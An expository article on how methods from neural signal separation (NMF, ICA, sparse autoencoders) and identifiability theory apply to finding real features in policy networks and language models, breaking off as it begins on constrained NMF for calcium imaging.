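# Testing Whether Features Found in Policy Networks and Language Models Are Real: Methods from Neural Signal Separation

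## Extracted components and what it means for one to be real

Signal separation is the task of recovering individual signals from recordings in which they are added together. Neuroscientists face it whenever one electrode picks up several neurons, or one pixel of a microscope image collects light from two overlapping cells. They split such recordings into components with matrix factorization and related methods, and have spent decades finding out which components to trust. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained neural networks, have since applied the same family of methods to game-playing agents, robot controllers and language models, hoping to find the properties of the world that a network represents.

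An analyst who asks these methods for ten components gets ten, whether the recording contains ten signals, three, or only noise. Deciding which of the ten are real requires both evidence and a definition of "real", because people in both fields use the word for several different things.

### The mixing model

A source is a signal that exists before any mixing, such as the activity of one neuron. Suppose there are two sources, P and Q, and three sensors. Sensor 1 picks up only P, at double strength. Sensor 2 picks up both equally, and sensor 3 picks up only Q, at triple strength. The values at four moments might be as follows.

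| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source P | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Source Q | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 (2P) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sensor 2 (P + Q) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Sensor 3 (3Q) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In matrix form this is X = AS. X holds the sensor readings, S holds the activities of the sources, and A is the mixing matrix, whose columns, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), give each source's footprint on the sensors. The experimenter has only X and must work out both A and S. *Review of data processing of functional optical microscopy for neuroscience* (Benisty, Song et al., 2022) uses the same equation for videos of living brain tissue. There, X has a row for each pixel and a column for each frame, each column of A is the shape of one cell, and each row of S is that cell's brightness over time. Neural network researchers usually call A a dictionary.

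Other pairs of matrices also give the same X. For example, we can keep P's footprint and replace Q's with the sum of the two, (2, 2, 3). The readings are unchanged if the activities are 1, −1, 1, 0 for P's footprint and 0, 1, 1, 0 for the new one. Both pairs reconstruct the data perfectly, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction quality. We have to make an assumption about the sources, and the three methods that matter here make different ones.

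**Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF)** minimizes the squared error ‖X − AS‖² while allowing no negative entries in A or S. This constraint rules out the rival answer above, which contains a −1. Non-negativity suits calcium imaging, where a neuron's activity raises fluorescence above a baseline. Benisty and colleagues point out that it suits voltage imaging less well, because voltage also dips below baseline.

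**Independent component analysis (ICA)** allows negative numbers. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes a version in which the sources are statistically independent and do not follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). Loosely speaking, a sum of independent signals is closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so ICA searches for weighted sums of the sensor readings whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible. The basic model has as many components as sensors and no noise. When there are more sensors than components, analysts often first reduce the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Given a long enough recording, the rival answer fails here too, because one of its activity rows is P minus Q, which is not independent of Q.

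**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit is a latent. For an input vector x, in the formulation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder computes the latents and the decoder adds up their directions:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and f is typically a function that sets negative values to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary. Training minimizes the average of

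‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the latents' activations. A larger λ buys fewer active latents at the price of a worse reconstruction, and some variants fix the number of active latents outright. The assumption is that few sources are active at any moment. There may, however, be far more sources than sensors: the dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many directions as the input has dimensions.

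All of these assumptions can fail quietly. Delete moment 2 from the table, so that Q never occurs without P. The rival answer now has no negative entries, and NMF has no ground for preferring the truth. Sparsity does worse. If every direction has length one, a normalization that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as common in practice, the penalty comes to about 9.9 for the true answer and 8.6 for the false one. (The general conditions under which the data leave only one answer are a subject of their own.)

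### From sensors to neurons

A policy network maps what an agent observes to its choice of action. In a game-playing agent, the network takes in the pixels of the screen and outputs a probability for each button. Its layers are made of simple units, also called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation. The activations of a layer with d neurons form a list of d numbers, or a point in a d-dimensional activation space. Recording this list over thousands of frames gives a data matrix X, with a row for each neuron instead of each sensor and a column for each frame. A language model gives the same kind of matrix, with fragments of text instead of frames.

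In a network, features take the place of the sources. A feature is a property of the input or situation that the network represents. The usual proposal, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. This has the same form as before, X = AS. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates the hypothesis with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal in the Wimbledon final, whose representation should contain a direction for tennis, one for each player, one for England, one for decisive victories, and so on.

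There are more such properties than neurons. Superposition is the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is present, independently, on a small share p of inputs, and the network stores only the difference h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 then means that f₁ is present, and −1 means that f₂ is. The code fails only when both are present and cancel to zero, which happens with probability p². When p is 1%, a decoder that uses the sign of h accounts for 99% of the variance in each feature. A linear decoder accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are.

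PCA and ICA return at most as many components as there are dimensions, so they cannot list all the features of a layer in superposition. This is the main reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things does not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap.

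### Four meanings of "real"

Recovery means that a component matches a source. Testing for it requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of the sources. A reconstruction can have high explained variance, the share of the data's variation that it captures, without recovering the sources. On synthetic data, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that scored well on explained variance but missed most of the true features.

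Stability means that the component reappears in a new run or on a new dataset, which often does not happen. Two SAEs trained on the same data can learn different dictionaries, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even consistent dictionaries do not guarantee consistent activations.

External agreement means the component tracks something measured independently, such as an animal's running speed or the position of a piece on a board. Causal role means the system uses the component, so removing it (ablation) or boosting it (steering) changes the system's behavior.

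A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner shows how one of the four can hold without the others. Its designer has planted four signals in the network: distance to the wall, room brightness, floor vibration, and an internal counter that corresponds to nothing outside the robot. Only the wall signal affects the wheels.

- One run of a factorization method hits the counter's direction exactly, and no later run finds it again. That is recovery and nothing else.
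- A filter that the analyst applies to every recording leaves the same ripple each time. The ripple is perfectly stable, but it is not a source, it follows nothing in the room, and the robot cannot use something that came into being after the recording.
- A blend of brightness and vibration, in proportions that change with every run, still rises and falls with a light meter on the shelf. It matches neither source, and removing it leaves the steering alone.
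- Another run returns a muddle of all four signals. It agrees with no instrument and looks different next time, yet deleting it makes the robot bump into walls, because some of the wall signal went with it.

Definitions in the field often combine these claims. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) provisionally defines a feature as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses in its task. This definition requires external agreement and a causal role, but not recovery or stability. Shi and colleagues separate the claims more finely, on a six-level scale. They treat finding a feature's direction and showing that the network uses it as separate results, neither of which establishes the other.

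Published papers often move from one claim to another that their evidence doesn't support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. A typical example involves a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it in its computation. The reverse error occurs with steering, which adds a direction to the activations. This may reliably make a model more polite, but the direction may mix several concepts or push the model in a way its own computation never does.

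### Cells exist, features are a hypothesis

The analogy between brains and networks has a weak point, and it runs in both directions.

In microscopy, the instrument causes much of the mixing. Light scatters, tissue above and below the focal plane glows, and cells overlap in the image. But the cells exist independently of the microscope, so there is a fact about which neuron produced a flash of light, even when nobody can determine it from the video. Other instruments can sometimes provide the answer. Benisty and colleagues mention electrodes that record a few of the same cells during imaging, and electron microscope reconstructions of the imaged tissue.

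Measurement is almost no problem in a network. A researcher can read every activation exactly and change anything at will, which no neuroscientist can do in a brain. Joshi and colleagues list interventions on inputs, activations, learned features and weights. But there is no guarantee that a network contains separate things to find. If features are mixed, the mixing happened inside the network during training, and no second instrument can measure them before that. Peng and colleagues note that if two features are always active together, no method could separate them using the activations. Factorizing the video would also fail to separate two neurons that are always active together, but an anatomist could still see two cell bodies.

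Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers mostly use "feature" for any meaningful information they can extract from the activations, without a strong commitment to underlying sources. Under that usage, one cannot ask whether a feature recovers an underlying source, so one has to judge whether it is real by the other three senses.

Peng and colleagues make the best recent case for asking it anyway. They prove that if a network's representations are built from sparse features and the inputs are varied enough, any dictionary that is smaller than the true one and describes every input exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They compare features to words. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin a single word for the pair, but would then need an awkward construction to mention a tree on its own, so brevity favors separate words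 for "tree" and "sidewalk."

The theorem explicitly assumes that such features exist. It predicts that small SAEs should find the most common features and that larger SAEs should find them again. The paper tests this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two large embedding models, which turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs of roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of features matched. For PCA, mostly none did, and at most 15%. These results are good evidence that the features are stable, which is what one would expect if discrete features exist. They are not yet evidence that SAEs recover units inside the model, because texts on different subjects have a good deal in common and the matches could reflect regularities in language instead.

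Other evidence supports the skeptic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. They then trained SAEs on the decoder directions of other SAEs and found that single latents could be broken down into further interpretable parts. If latents are neither a complete list nor indivisible, it is hard to see them as the network's equivalent of cells. Peng and colleagues would answer that small dictionaries are bound to be incomplete, and that the broad features that seem to break up in mid-sized SAEs can return in larger ones, as happened in some of their tests. Some features may also not be single directions. Shi and colleagues describe work in which days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in a two-dimensional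 plane, though whether the circle is the basic unit is disputed.

A newer objection is that networks do have meaningful units, but these don't need to be unmixed. Cammarata makes this case in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, arguing that the field misread its classic examples of superposition and that a network's own neurons are its interpretable parts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output rather than what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. If this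 holds up, a network is more like the early recordings that Benisty and colleagues describe than a crowded microscope image. In those recordings, labeled cells were so sparse that they rarely overlapped, and averaging each cell's pixels was enough.

How well individual neurons serve as interpretable components is unsettled. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons per layer in the parts of one model that it tested, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same error limit. For each fragment of text, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every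 neuron is interpretable, an explanation of what a model does with one word gets longer as models grow.

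## When a decomposition has only one answer

In the three-sensor example, a false pair of footprints and activities reproduced every reading, and only an assumption about the sources could rule it out. A model is identifiable when its assumptions rule out every false solution that fits the data, so that the data determine the components except for their order and scale.

If a model is not identifiable, more data can't determine all of its parameters. Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate this with a program that simulates coin tosses. It draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on μ/σ, so it is the same for a mean of 1 and standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 3 and standard deviation of 6. A million tosses would give a precise estimate of the ratio but would not determine the mean.

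Matrix factorization has the same problem. Papers on NMF usually write X = WH, where W holds the footprints (A in the mixing model) and H the activities (S). For any invertible matrix Q,

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

so the footprints WQ and the activities Q⁻¹H give the same reconstruction, and no score computed from it can tell the two pairs apart. What a uniqueness theorem supplies is a set of conditions that exclude every Q except those that merely reorder or rescale the components.

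### Rotated sources in ICA

Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the two is a round cloud. Now rotate the cloud by any angle θ:

r₁ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

r₂ = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Since r₁² + r₂² = s₁² + s₂², the new pair has the same density as the old one, so it also consists of independent Gaussian signals with variance 1. If R is the rotation matrix, the sensor readings are x = As = (ARᵀ)r, and A and ARᵀ fit their distribution equally well.

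With other distributions, the rotation can be detected because it makes the signals dependent. If each source is an independent coin flip, +1 or −1, a 45° rotation produces only the pairs (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). The two rotated signals are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other is zero.

In 1994, Pierre Comon proved the general result that ICA with an invertible square mixing matrix is identifiable if and only if at most one source is Gaussian (as stated in Wang and Seigal, 2026, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*). The proof relies on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable that appears in both sums is Gaussian. Any rival independent components are weighted sums of the true sources, so a non-Gaussian source can appear in only one of them. A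 single Gaussian source can't appear in more than one either, because two components that shared only that source would be correlated.

If the recordings are ordered in time, two other methods can separate the sources, even Gaussian ones. The first uses autocorrelation, the correlation of a signal with its own past. Suppose s₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one moment to the next, and s₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Then the correlation between r₁ now and r₂ one moment ago is (0.1 − 0.9) sin θ cos θ, or −0.4 at 45°. For the true sources it is zero. The second method uses non-stationarity. If s₁ has variance 4 during some stretch of the recording while s₂ still has variance 1, the covariance of r₁ and r₂ in that stretch is (1 − 4) sin θ cos θ, which again reveals the rotation. The first method fails when the sources have identical autocorrelations, and the second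 fails when their variances rise and fall together.

### Zeros and pure samples in NMF

Non-negativity rules out many rivals, but often not all. Take two components at two moments, with

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Q = [[1, 0.2], [0, 1]]

Then Q⁻¹ = [[1, −0.2], [0, 1]], and

Q⁻¹H = [[1.8, 0.6], [1, 2]]

which has no negative entries. Neither has WQ, which is W with a fifth of its first column added to its second. So W, H and WQ, Q⁻¹H are both valid and fit equally well. In fact any number from 0 to 0.5 could take the place of 0.2. At 0.5 the first row of activities becomes (1.5, 0), and a larger number would push that zero below zero. The rivals run out where the zeros are.

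The factorization X = WH is unique if W and H have enough zeros in the right places. Let r be the number of components, and suppose that r rows of W, after reordering, form a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries, and that r columns of H do too. Then X has rank r, so any other exact factorization with r components has the form (WQ)(Q⁻¹H) for some invertible Q.

1. In the r special rows, WQ is just the rows of Q times positive numbers. WQ has no negative entries, so neither has Q.
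2. In the r special columns, Q⁻¹H is the columns of Q⁻¹ times positive numbers. So Q⁻¹ has no negative entries either.
3. Write M for Q⁻¹. Since QM is the identity, the sum Qᵢ₁M₁ⱼ + … + QᵢᵣMᵣⱼ is zero whenever i ≠ j. None of its terms is negative, so each is zero.
4. Suppose row i of Q had positive entries in two columns, k and l. Then rows k and l of M would be zero everywhere except in column i. One would be a multiple of the other, and M would have no inverse, but its inverse is Q.
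5. So each row of Q has exactly one positive entry, and no two of these share a column. Q only reorders and rescales.

A matrix that contains a scaled identity is called separable. If H is separable, every component has a pure sample, a moment when it alone is active. If W is separable, every component has a sensor that no other component reaches. The three-sensor example had both until deleting moment 2 removed one source's only pure sample. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the idea comes from images that record many wavelengths per pixel, where researchers call it the pure-pixel assumption. It means that for every material in the scene, some pixel shows only that material. In a game-playing agent, a pure sample would be a frame in which only one component is active.

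Gillis and Rajkó (2022) point out in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that few datasets are separable in both factors. They also give a necessary condition for a factorization to be unique. No component may be active at every moment when another is active, and the same must hold for footprints. Otherwise, one can subtract a little of the other component's activity from the first's and adjust the footprints to compensate. With two components, this condition is also sufficient.

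### Scattered samples

A decomposition can be unique even without pure samples, meaning samples that show one part by itself. *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) proves this for images of objects with movable parts. The proof requires that each image be a non-negative sum of parts, that each part in each position have a pixel of its own, and that the dataset contain every combination of positions.

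The Swimmer test set has 256 images of a stick figure with a torso and four limbs, each limb in one of four positions. A published NMF program separated all 16 limb positions correctly, but traces of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso is in every image, which violates Gillis and Rajkó's condition on activity. A feature that is active on every input to a network could contaminate other components in the same way.

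Later work replaced pure samples with a weaker geometric condition. With three components, dividing each sample's activities by their sum turns the sample into a point in a triangle, with pure samples at the corners. Separability requires a sample at every corner. The sufficiently scattered condition requires only that the region spanned by the samples contain the circle inscribed in the triangle, plus a technical rule about where the two may touch. For r components, the circle becomes the cone of all vectors h with

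h₁ + … + hᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖h‖

For three components, six samples are enough to guarantee a unique decomposition if each sample mixes two components in a 4:1 ratio and omits the third, with the six samples covering every such arrangement. If the ratio is 2:1 instead, the six points form a regular hexagon, which also fits inside an upside-down copy of the triangle of possible mixtures, so the decomposition is no longer guaranteed to be unique.

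The factorization is unique if both W and H are sufficiently scattered. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes this as the main result of the work that introduced the condition. Each component must be zero in some of the samples, because the samples must reach every boundary of the region of non-negative vectors, as *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains. *Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (2020) notes that randomly generated factors are more likely to be sufficiently scattered or separable when they have more rows, meaning more samples, and that scattering is easier to achieve than separability. Checking whether a factor is sufficiently scattered is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

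### When only some components are fixed

A dataset can determine one component without determining the others. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a component's footprint is unique if the component has a pure sample and all the other components can be distinguished using only the sensors that this component does not reach. Formally, the second condition is that the other footprints, restricted to those sensors, have rank r − 1.

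One of their examples shows why the pure sample is not enough. Three samples from four sensors read

(2, 1, 1, 0), (2, 3, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 3, 2)

One exact factorization takes the samples themselves as the components, so (2, 1, 1, 0) appears in pure form. Another uses

(1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2)

The first sample is now the sum of two components, and the other samples are the third component plus twice the first or second. Only sensor 4 reads 0 in (2, 1, 1, 0), and it reads 2 for both of the other samples, so it doesn't distinguish them. Adding a fifth sensor that reads 0, 1 and 2 for the three samples makes the component (2, 1, 1, 0, 0) unique.

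Even without the fifth sensor, every factorization close to the first one contains (2, 1, 1, 0). An algorithm that always starts near that answer would keep returning it. Gillis and Rajkó note that restarting from different points can show that a factorization is not unique, but generally can't produce all the alternatives.

### More directions than neurons

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary D has more directions than the layer has neurons, so some nonzero vectors v satisfy Dv = 0. Adding such a v to the latents z leaves the reconstruction Dz unchanged. Therefore, even if we know the dictionary exactly, the reconstruction does not determine the latents unless they are sparse.

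The spark of D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that if the spark exceeds 2m, there is at most one way to write an input with m active latents. Suppose two different codes z and z′, each with m active latents, gave the same input. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2m nonzero entries, so 2m or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the spark exceeding 2m.

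Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so researchers often use coherence, the largest absolute cosine μ between any two directions. A classical bound guarantees unique codes when m < (1 + 1/μ)/2. With 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is at least about 0.015 for any choice of directions, so the bound never covers more than 33 active latents. Ordinary SAEs do much worse because their dictionaries often contain a direction and its near-opposite, whose absolute cosine is close to 1.

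The restricted isometry property is less crude. It requires, for some small δ,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most k active latents, so that each small group of directions is nearly perpendicular. The number of groups is far too large to check. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore checks only groups that the data produce, namely the latents active on either of two inputs. This is easy to measure on a trained SAE, but the resulting guarantee is approximate and covers only inputs like those in the data.

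If the dictionary is also unknown, the samples have to be varied as well as sparse. Suppose two latents are active at a time. Inputs that use latents 1 and 2 lie on one plane, and inputs that use latents 1 and 3 lie on another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of latent 1. Finding a plane takes at least three samples, because any two lie on some plane through the origin. With k active latents, it takes at least k + 1 samples that use the same latents. If latents 1 and 2 always appear together, no pair of planes isolates either. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore assumes that for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other.

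Applying these results to real SAEs is difficult. *Enforcing Orderedness* cites a proof that an SAE with a fixed number of active latents has unique features if it reconstructs its inputs perfectly, but trained SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly. According to Shi and colleagues, the best solutions of the SAE objective recover the true features only under stringent sparsity, and the objective can favor defects such as latents that never fire. Because network activations may not come from sparse sources, *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) sets aside the question of recovery and derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have, whatever the data.

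ICA can also handle more sources than sensors under some conditions. Wang and Seigal report that if no source is Gaussian, the mixing matrix is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are parallel. With two or more Gaussian sources, it is never identifiable. They prove that with exactly one Gaussian source, a matrix with columns a₁, …, a_J is identifiable if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ equals bbᵀ for any direction b that isn't parallel to one of the columns.

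Their counterexample has two sensors. Let s₁ and s₂ be exponentially distributed, r₁ and r₂ Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and all four independent. The sensors read

x₁ = s₁ + r₁ + r₂

x₂ = s₂ + 2r₂

One decomposition of these data has sources s₁ + r₁, s₂ and r₂, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Another has sources s₁, s₂ − r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). In each decomposition, the sources are independent of one another and one of them is Gaussian.

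Such accidents are rare when there are many sensors. For mixing matrices without special structure, Wang and Seigal prove identifiability for up to I(I − 1)/2 sources on I sensors, where I is at least 3. With 4,096 neurons, that is more than eight million sources. The result covers only the directions. When there are more sources than sensors, even the exact mixing matrix is not enough to recover how active each source was. The result also requires the sources to be independent, and features of text rarely are. For example, an article about Wimbledon is usually also about tennis.

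### Nonlinear mixing

If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, x = f(s), independence is no longer enough to determine the sources. Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen established this in 1999, generalizing a construction that Georges Darmois had published in the early 1950s. For example, given the heights and weights of a large group of people, we can replace each person's weight with their percentile among people of the same height. The percentile is evenly spread from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two qualify as independent sources. But we could equally start from weight, or from any smooth mixture of height and weight, and construct a second variable independent of it. Non-Gaussianity doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give each signal whatever distribution we like.

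Time or side information can remove the ambiguity. Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved identifiability in 2016 for recordings that fall into known segments. The distributions of the sources change from one segment to the next, but f stays the same. In the simplest version, the log-density of source i in segment τ is

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λ_{τ,i} qᵢ(sᵢ)

where only λ depends on the segment. The log-density of the data is the sum of these terms plus one that depends on f. Subtracting one segment from another cancels everything that does not change, including the troublesome term from f, and leaves a linear mixture of the functions qᵢ(sᵢ). With more segments than dimensions and enough variation among them, linear ICA can do the rest. It returns qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ, which in some models means only the square of the source.

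In 2017 the same pair extended the result to sources that depend strongly enough on their own past. The extra constraints come from the sources being independent of each other at every time delay. Later versions replace the segment number with any observed variable that changes the sources' distributions, such as which person a recording came from.

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, do without such a variable by assuming that each source affects few sensors, so that for every source there is a set of sensors with only that source in common. Under this and some technical conditions, any other solution has a denser pattern of connections between sources and sensors, so searching for the sparsest pattern finds the sources. The same idea can make the sources identifiable in linear ICA even when they are Gaussian, because rotating a sparse mixing matrix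 fills in its zeros.

### Tight scattering, and complete or sparse codes

Most of these theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a dataset that fails them may still have a unique answer. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness in one kind of network, the non-negative affine autoencoder. Its hidden units compute z = W_in x + b_in, which must be non-negative, and a second layer with weights W_out must reconstruct x exactly. Training minimizes the average of ‖z‖² plus λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²) under these constraints.

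Because a unit can't go below zero, a unit that carries one source needs an offset as large as the magnitude of the source's lowest value. This offset raises the unit's energy, which is its average squared activity. If two sources have perpendicular footprints of equal length and independently take the values +1 and −1, the data form a square. A unit that carries one source then has an energy of 2. Units rotated by 45° would need larger offsets and have an energy of 3, so the optimum gives each source its own unit. If only one source is active at a time, the data are instead (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Separate units then have an energy of 1.5 and rotated units have an energy of 1, so the optimum mixes the sources.

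The general condition is tight scattering. Centre the sources on their means and draw an ellipse

xᵀF⁻¹x = 1

that just fits in a box reaching, along each axis, as far as the source's nearer extreme. The tilt of the ellipse depends on λ, on the sources' covariance and on the angles between their footprints. The optimum gives each unit at most one source if and only if the region spanned by the data contains this ellipse and touches it only along the axes. The square above contains its ellipse, which is a circle, and the diamond does not. Since the footprints affect the tilt, changing only the mixing can make a recoverable set of sources unrecoverable, or the reverse.

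Dorrell and colleagues also prove a related result for neurons that have already been recorded. If a population's non-negative responses are scattered widely enough, every rotation other than a reordering pushes some response below zero. They applied this result to grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves and come in modules with different spacings. Pairs of idealized cells from two modules met the scatter condition unless the spatial frequency of one module was close to a whole-number multiple of the other's.

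The autoencoder theorem assumes fewer sources than sensors, so it doesn't cover superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) covers networks trained to classify, both with and without superposition. In its model, n hidden variables generate each input, and the log-odds of the labels depend on n′ linear combinations of these variables. If the layer has at least n′ neurons, the part of its activity that affects the output is a linear function of the hidden variables when the training loss is at its minimum. With fewer neurons, the best solution is generally nonlinear.

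Even when a layer's activations are linear in the hidden variables, each neuron can still be any linear mixture of them. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions under which the variables can be separated. In the complete case, the layer has as many neurons as there are hidden variables. If activations are non-negative and as small as possible, and the hidden variables are non-negative and follow particular exponential distributions, each neuron carries one variable. In the sparse case, there are more variables than neurons, but at most k are active at once. If the labels depend on the variables through a matrix with a spark above 2k, the network's own mixing matrix has the same spark, and a sparse code can in principle recover every variable. This may explain why SAEs succeed, but it applies only if the labels depend on no more combinations of the variables than the layer has neurons.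 Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap between their theory and real systems to be the assumption that a true sparse process underlies the data.

### Checking the conditions on a network

Applying a uniqueness theorem to activations requires knowing that its assumptions hold, or having a result which shows that small violations do little harm. For most of the theorems, that knowledge is hard to get.

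| Result | What the activations must satisfy | Whether a researcher can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ICA | No more features than neurons; independent features, at most one Gaussian; no noise | Partly: tests can show that the returned components are dependent or Gaussian, but not how many features exist |
| NMF with pure samples | No negative values; an exact fit; a sample and a neuron for each component alone | Yes, on the returned factors |
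| NMF with scattered samples | No negative values; an exact fit; both factors scattered | NP-hard in general, though a component that is never silent rules it out |
| Sparse dictionaries | Few active features, in varied combinations; nearly perpendicular directions within each group | Partly: the directions are measurable on a trained SAE, the true combinations are not |
| Overcomplete ICA | Independent features, at most one Gaussian | No fast test of a given matrix is known; counting features and neurons gives a rule of thumb |
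| Nonlinear ICA with segments | The same mixing in every segment; more segments than dimensions; independent features | The segments can be counted, but the mixing and the features are hidden |
| Tight scattering | Fewer features than neurons; features spread widely enough for their footprints | Only with ground truth |
| Complete or sparse codes | A classifier at its best possible loss; labels that follow the assumed model | Only in simulations |

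NMF has the most useful uniqueness theorems because they apply to any exact factorization the researcher has found. If W and H both contain a scaled identity, no other non-negative factorization of that size fits. However, real fits are only approximate, and a unique factorization does not prove that the network computes with those components.

All these results concern exact or optimal solutions, and none shows that training reaches one. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not of the method used to estimate it. Dorrell and colleagues turn their problem into a convex one, so every local optimum is global, but the convex problem is still NP-hard. Zhou and Klindt assume that training finds the global minimum.

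In simulations, they built data that met the spark condition, trained a network on it, and tried to recover the hidden variables from the network's activations. A sparse decoder with access to the true variables recovered them almost perfectly. Dictionary learning without that access reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time and did notably worse when more were active, although the theorem guaranteed a unique answer in every case.

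## Calcium imaging: separating neurons that overlap in a video

Zhou and Klindt generated their own data, so they could tell that dictionary learning had missed some of the hidden variables. Neuroscientists who film living brains rarely have the correct answer to compare against, but they know the video contains cells, and they have developed several ways to check whether a component is a cell.

In calcium imaging, neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so a burst of firing appears as a transient, a quick rise in brightness followed by a decay that can last seconds. A two-photon microscope films this by sweeping a focused laser across one plane of tissue, often 30 times a second.

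A pixel picks up light from neighboring cells, from tissue just outside the imaging plane, and from passing dendrites and axons, the thin branches through which neurons receive and send signals. Branches too fine to make out add a flickering haze called neuropil. *Decontaminate Traces From Fluorescence Calcium Imaging Videos Using Targeted Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Bao, Redington and colleagues, 2022) shows one neuron's brightness trace with four labeled transients. In the video frames, only one of them has the shape of the neuron. The other three come from a dendrite, a flicker of the background and a neighboring cell, which can't be determined from the trace alone.

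### Constrained NMF step by step

A widely used way to unmix such videos is constrained NMF, or CNMF. In the version that Pnevmatikakis, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *A structured matrix factorization framework for large scale calcium imaging data analysis*, describe, the model of the video is

Y = AC + bfᵀ + E

Y is the video, A holds the footprints as before, and each row of C is one cell's calcium over time. The background is a single image b whose brightness f changes from frame to frame, and E is noise. Footprints and background can't be negative. The time courses obey a stricter rule:

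c(t) = γc(t − 1) + s(t), with s(t) ≥ 0

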